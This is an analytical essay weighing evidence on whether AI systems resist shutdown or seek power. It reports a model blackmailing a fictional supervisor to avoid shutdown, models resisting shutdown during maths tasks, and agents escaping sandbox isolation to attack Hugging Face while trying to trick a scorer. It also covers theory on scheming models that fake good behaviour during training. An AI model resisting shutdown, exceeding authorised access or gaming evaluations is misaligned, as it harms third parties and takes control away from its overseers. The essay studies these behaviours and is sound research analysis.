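Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree, meaning that they will have some goals that people would not want. A machine that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. A catastrophe requires much worse misalignment, such as a machine that cares far too little about people losing control of their future, or one that values something else so much that achieving it would outweigh that loss.

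Suppose that a machine gives human disempowerment a value of −1,000,000 and each cup of green tea a value of 1. It would take control if doing so added two million cups. If its total value for tea levelled off at 100, tea could never outweigh the disempowerment. So the danger depends on whether the total value levels off, and how soon, as well as on how strong the preference is. Nobody knows whether training tends to produce preferences that level off.

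Thorstad finds no argument that misalignment will reach the level required for catastrophe. The agents that hoarded keys were very simple, and he expects broader training to make such mistakes rarer and milder. When he suggested to GPT-4o that it collect keys and ignore the chests, it replied that the game rewards only opened chests. A model's answers are weak evidence of how it will act, but the CoinRun results support his view that varied training helps. His argument is weakest for situations that training cannot include. Developers can put coins in random places, but they can't safely give a system thousands of real opportunities to take control of a country and correct it when it does. They have to use imitations and hope that the system behaves the same way in real situations.

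### Can anyone count the possible goals?

Some writers count goals to fill the gap that Thorstad identifies. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines whether a system might perform well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming. If performing well is a good way to gain power, a machine with almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, has a reason to behave well until its developers trust it. A system that behaves well without scheming must have a much more specific goal, so the possible systems that do well in training include many more schemers than non-schemers.

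Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a system that is somewhat more capable than humans, has coherent goals, knows it is in training, and learned by the usual methods on long real-world tasks. According to Belrose and Pope, he prefers a "hazy" version of the argument, in which training seems to have many ways to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight.

Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. Researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs, and it learned to add. Someone who simply counted the rules that fit the training data would have predicted failure on new pairs, because a rule can fit those 992 pairs and give any answers for the rest, so almost all such rules are useless on new pairs. Other researchers deliberately built networks that did perfectly on their training data and no better than chance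 on new data. These networks were close to the good ones that ordinary training finds, but ordinary training did not produce them.

They argue that the mistake is to give every possibility an equal chance. A falling die can turn to any angle but almost never lands on a corner. If people can divide up the possibilities however they like, they can give anything a 50% chance by saying that it either happens or doesn't.

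The parody defeats the argument from counting alone, but scheming is harder to detect than ordinary failure. A network that has merely memorised its examples does badly on new ones, which is how researchers know that most networks do more than memorise. A capable schemer would do well on new examples too, because it plans to, so success on them can't establish that schemers are rare.

A fair count would weight each goal by the chance that training leads to it. Suppose that there are N scheming goals for every harmless one, and that training is k times as likely to produce a given harmless goal as a given scheming one. The chance of a schemer is then

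N / (N + k).

With N at 1,000, a made-up figure, the result depends entirely on k:

| k | Chance of a schemer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

The second row matches Carlsmith's estimate, and the third matches Belrose and Pope's, which puts the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith's figure assumes a system capable of scheming, while theirs covers future AI in general. Researchers would have to measure k to choose between the two estimates, and nobody has done that.

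Several things would affect k. Training tends to favour simple rules, which is probably why the CoinRun agent learned to seek the coin rather than follow one of the countless strange rules that also fitted its training. But when the coin was always at the end, the simple rule was to go right, so simplicity helps only if the training rules out simpler wrong goals. Scheming also takes extra thought, since the system must work out how good behaviour serves its real aim and watch for a chance to stop behaving well. Carlsmith thinks this disadvantage probably outweighs any advantage that schemers gain from simpler goals, and that developers could increase it by putting systems under time pressure. Before a system understands that it is in training, it has no reason to pretend, so training will penalise a scheming goal whenever it leads to worse performance.

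Belrose and Pope are right that we can infer almost nothing from the number of bad goals alone. Their own 0.1% estimate needs support from evidence about training, and the evidence they offer is suggestive at best. For example, they point out that networks tend to learn rules whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that it could escape.

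### Building something other than an agent

If training might give an agent bad goals, developers could avoid building agents. Bales and colleagues note that Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in 2019 that people can and should build advanced AI without goals of this kind. He pictured many services, each of which would do a limited job and then stop, without needing a plan for the world. One might design a bridge and another check the design, while people decide whether to build it.

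In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made a related proposal called Scientist AI. One part of the system would form theories to explain what it observes, and the other would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would try to describe the world accurately and would have no preference about what happens. It could also estimate the chance that an AI agent's next action will do serious harm, and block the action if that chance is too high.

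Both designs remove the motive instead of trying to make it good. But someone can easily turn a system that answers questions into an agent by asking which action would best achieve their goal, carrying it out, reporting what happened and asking again. A program called Auto-GPT did much the same by giving ChatGPT access to the internet and other tools.

He also has a reason to do it, because people are slow. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and the AI needs one minute for each. On its own, it finishes in 3 hours and 20 minutes. If a person spends five minutes checking every step, the task takes 20 hours. Grace points out that such delays matter less for large, one-off decisions, much as a person buying a house has time to get out a calculator. She also thinks people will hesitate to use agents whose values they can't verify. Drexler's arrangement could therefore compete where the stakes are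 high and the steps are few, but not where a job needs hundreds of quick decisions.

In 2022, Grace described a possible future in which customers mostly wanted systems that turn text into other text or pictures, and companies could easily avoid building agents. By 2026, the leading companies were selling agents that work for hours at a time and using them in their own research. A company that gave them up would fall behind its rivals, so non-agentic systems are unlikely to replace agents unless governments require it. Companies are more likely to adopt Bengio's guard, because they could add it to the agents they already sell. But like the grading model that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggested, it might miss harm planned by a more capable system.

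### In the system but not in the design

It may seem odd to credit an agent with a motive that nobody can find in its code. Langosco and colleagues offer a test that looks only at behaviour. They take a record of what the system did, τ, and compare two probabilities: the chance of that behaviour if the system is pursuing some goal, and the chance if it is just following a fixed routine. They treat it as pursuing a goal if

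p_agent(τ) > p_routine(τ).

They tried this in a small grid world. A program that kept heading for its target's old location from any starting point had a more than 99.9% probability of being an agent by this measure. A program that had memorised a single route, and wandered about when it started elsewhere, had a probability of about 7%. Belrose and Pope, who think that goals are only a way of describing patterns of behaviour, could accept this test because it does not require a goal to be stored anywhere inside the machine.

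In this sense, the agent in the maze had a motive to collect keys. Its designers caused the motive by training the agent where keys were scarce, but they did not choose the motive and could not have discovered it by reading their program or its reward. Calo's word "programmed" covers this case only if it includes every unforeseen effect of training. If it does, the no-motive claim is not very reassuring, because people could program a wish for power into a machine without knowing it. The experiments with keys and coins show that unprogrammed goals are possible, but only tests on large models can show whether those models have acquired more dangerous ones.

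## What experiments and incidents show about motives

A language model might resist shutdown in a test for any of several reasons. It might want survival or control for its own sake. It might resist only because it can't finish its task once it is off, like the robot sent to fetch coffee. Conflicting instructions might have confused it. Or it might be playing a part, because the scenario reads like a story about a rogue machine.

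All four explanations are compatible with a high rate of resistance to shutdown, so a test provides little evidence about motives unless it compares conditions. A model that values survival for its own sake should resist even when shutdown would not interfere with its task. A model that resists in order to finish its task should stop resisting once the task is done. If the model is confused, clearer instructions should end the resistance. If it is role-playing, its resistance should depend on how much the scenario resembles fiction.

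### Blackmail in a fictional company

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the best-known test, which Anthropic ran in 2025. The model Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In other versions, models sometimes used blackmail when replacement was the only threat they faced, and explicit warnings in their instructions did not reliably stop them.

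We would expect a model that valued its own survival to use blackmail even with no task at stake. But the scenario also resembles a thriller, with a secret, a threat and a deadline. Language models learn from human writing, in which a character in that position often uses the secret. A model that was only playing such a character would send the same email, and it would do the same harm if the email account were real. The motive still matters for predicting what the model would do elsewhere, because a model that is following a plot has no reason to resist shutdown when the plot doesn't call for it.

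In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute compare research on whether AI systems scheme with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers were too quick to attribute human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had taught a chimpanzee called Nim to sign, later concluded from videotapes that Nim was largely copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues want research on AI scheming to continue but to avoid the same mistakes.

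To find out whether the model in the blackmail test made threats in order to survive, researchers would have to run the same scenario without the planned shutdown. In a hypothetical example, if a model threatened the supervisor in 60 of 100 runs with the planned shutdown and 50 of 100 without it, the shutdown would explain only about 10 of the 60 threats. Something else in the scenario would have to explain the rest.

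### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit, tested how thirteen leading models behaved when shutdown conflicted with a task. Each model was asked to solve a series of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it received a warning that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

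Telling the models to comply with shutdown greatly reduced resistance in two of them. GPT-5 never resisted and o3 did so in only 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. When the instructions added that it should comply even if this interrupted its work, Grok 4's rate fell only to 67%. It fell to 2% when the instructions gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, thought the original instructions were ambiguous, because the user asked for answers to all the problems and then announced a shutdown that would prevent this, without saying which mattered more. They ran a similar test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times in each condition, and counted anything except immediate compliance as resistance. Gemini complied in 7% of runs when it had no instruction about shutdown, and in 84% when they told it to allow one. When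 they made clear that shutdown took priority over everything else, it complied every time. It still complied every time when they added that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model.

The most informative condition restored the unclear instructions but let Gemini finish its problems before the shutdown. It complied in all 1,000 runs, which is still compatible with a noncompliance rate of up to about 0.3%. A model that valued survival for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist after the last problem as before it. Gemini's written reasoning also included speculation that the shutdown notice was a trick, or that the real puzzle was to get past it, so role-play may have contributed to the earlier resistance.

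Palisade's researchers agree that the models were trying to finish the task and had no general wish to survive. The two teams got different results on how completely instructions solve the problem. When the DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording, it worked less well than their own, which suggests that small changes in phrasing matter a great deal.

Thorstad doubts that Palisade's results are much evidence of whether future systems would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe. No serious harm was at stake, this was one study of one task, and clearer instructions removed the behaviour in DeepMind's tests. He adds that most of the resistance came from Grok 4, which other researchers already considered unusually risky. But Grok 4 accounted for most of it only in the runs that included an instruction to comply. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

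Elsewhere in the paper, Thorstad describes how his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog would rather eat it, but not if his owner objects. GPT-5 behaved similarly, carrying on by default but stopping when the instructions required it to. If developers can tell a system in plain English that a constraint outranks its task, and the system obeys, they can control many instrumental motives without removing them.

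But an instruction to allow shutdown covers only shutdown. A system with a long task might find other unwelcome ways to complete it, as the coffee robot did when it locked the door. And a machine that works out in each new task that it should avoid interruption will be as hard to interrupt as one that has always wanted to live.

### Power-seeking answers during training

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so the instrumental convergence thesis might lead us to expect more power-seeking as training goes on. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers released versions from many stages of its training. They gave 16 of these versions the same 76 tasks from the InstrumentalEval benchmark, covering behaviour such as evading shutdown, making copies of oneself and pretending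 to be well-behaved. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer contained reasoning of this kind.

| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning which of two answers people prefer | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
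| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate nearly doubled, then fell to less than half its starting level. There were only 76 tasks, and the number of answers with such reasoning fell from 19 to 9 overall. Thirteen tasks stopped producing it and three started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The rate also fell overall in a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the model, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

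The judging is less reliable than the trend suggests. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of the final model's answers. But GPT-4o had found the reasoning in only 9 of the 76 answers, so a judge that marked it absent every time would also have agreed with GPT-4o on 88%. At the peak, the two judges agreed on 55% of answers, compared with 54% for a judge that always marked the reasoning absent. Alparslan and colleagues advise caution about the absolute rates and do not claim that an answer of this kind reveals a goal inside the model.

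This result counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning will steadily make a model more inclined to seek power. It is weaker evidence about agents, because the training rewarded answers that a program could check, as in maths and coding, and collecting money or passwords doesn't help a model solve a maths problem. Training on long tasks in which resources do help could have a different effect.

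### Consistent and inconsistent failures

A system that pursues a harmful goal should go wrong in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' failures are, usually by giving them the same question at least 30 times. They divided each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

In the simplest case, bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 4 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance. A model that answers 4 half the time and −4 the other half has no bias and a variance of 16. Both models are always off by 4, but only the first always errs in the same direction.

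Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. They measured it in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time to a question about disconnection, which we would not expect from a model with a settled wish to survive.

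Larger models were not always more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, the errors of larger models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, errors tended to become less coherent as models grew, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues predict that AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a bad goal consistently.

Incoherence is a proportion, however, so it can rise even when both bias and variance fall. If a new version of a model cuts the squared bias from 0.10 to 0.02 and the variance from 0.10 to 0.06, its incoherence rises from 50% to 75%. The measure can also fail to detect a single goal pursued by different methods. A model trying to gain more time might plead with its supervisor in one run and deceive them in the next, and it would seem inconsistent to anyone who compared only its actions.

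An incoherent agent would struggle to carry out a long plot by itself. But Hägele and colleagues also found that combining several of a model's answers reduced its incoherence, so agents that compare answers and correct one another may be more coherent as a group than individually. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together on an aim that nobody had authorized.

### The attack on Hugging Face

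On 8 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to obtain a secret piece of data by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. Some tasks were impossible, which the test's designers had not intended. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them, many with impossible tasks, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

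Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conclude that the agents seemed to attack mainly in order to learn how the automated scorer worked. They hoped to trick it into passing them on tasks they could not do. The investigators examined 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, most of which had several reasons:

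| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or the records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carry out work that another agent had assigned | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

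AI tools did this sorting, and the investigators did not have time to check it in detail. The tools classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%.

None of these reasons resembles a wish to dominate people. Survival as a final goal also fits the evidence poorly, because some agents ended their own runs, or risked failing their own tasks, so that others could learn from the result. One agent decided that the sacrifice was "rational" even though it had a very large budget left. Such sacrifices are weaker evidence than they would be in a person, since the end of one run may not matter much to a model with thousands of other copies running.

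Yann LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed OpenAI for badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents. He called such incidents "totally preventable". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, also held OpenAI's management responsible.

LeCun is right that the goal came from OpenAI, which asked the agents to obtain flags. They were trying to get credit for doing so, and better isolation and a set of solvable tasks would probably have prevented the attack. But the agents did not do exactly what they were asked. Nobody asked them to break into another company, and many recognised that this was outside their task. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", while another decided to continue because "task impossible, peers doing it".

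LeCun's reading and that of Wijk and colleagues are compatible if we separate goals from means. The agents got their goal from the task, but chose a means that nobody had authorised. The 66 agents that sought shared infrastructure or credentials are fairly similar to Omohundro's chess robot, which gathers resources only to serve its goal.

LeCun's account does not explain the agents' concern for one another. They often shared discoveries that would not improve their own scores, though nobody had told them to help each other. They may have learned this from human writing about teamwork, or from training that rewarded cooperation. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the report, notes that by OpenAI's account its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether particular training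 runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

The agents also acted partly out of confusion. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would check how the flags had been obtained. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented such a check, so much of the effort that followed, including the attack, was meant to get around something that did not exist. This confusion differs from the incoherence that Hägele and colleagues measured, because the agents pursued their mistaken plan together for days.

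Role-play is a poor explanation, since Hugging Face was a real company and agents knew it. One called what it had found a "massive real HF security breach". In the 10 to 30 transcripts they checked for this, the investigators saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. But this is a small sample, and an agent's written reasoning may leave out its real reasons.

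A few agents showed restraint. One refused to take part, another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email a real person for access. Such scruples rarely changed what the agents did, and the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board around the height of the attack took part in it. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI had launched, but most of the others never joined the board.

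These figures do not measure how often models in public use would behave this way. Greenblatt attributes most of the activity to an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and only about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Geoffrey Hinton agrees with LeCun that AI systems get their goals from the people who set their tasks, but he finds this alarming. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that the systems' main concern is "to achieve whatever goal you give them" and that they "may derive subgoals" that make them want to get rid of people. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

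The agents chose an unauthorised means to an ordinary goal, though nobody had programmed them to do so. But they sought control over computers and information in order to pass a test, and they would need a much stronger reason to seek permanent power over people. METR wants future investigations to examine whether agents would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances. Nobody knows whether the July agents would have been.

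| Evidence | Survival or domination as a final goal | Control as a means | Confusion | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail test | Possible, but other explanations fit too | Possible | Possible | Plausible, because the scenario resembles a thriller |
| Shutdown tests | Evidence against it, because Gemini complied once it had finished its task | Good support, for finishing a task | Good support, because clearer instructions removed most resistance | Possible, because Gemini sometimes suspected a trick |
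| Answers at different stages of training | Cannot tell from written answers | Weak evidence that one kind of training reduces it | Cannot tell | Possible, because the model only had to write |
| Repeated questions | Some evidence against a stable goal in the models tested | Little bearing | Good support for inconsistent failure on long tasks | Little bearing |
| Hugging Face attack | No sign of it | Strong support, for passing a test | Some support, because agents misjudged the scorer | Unlikely, because agents knew the target was real |
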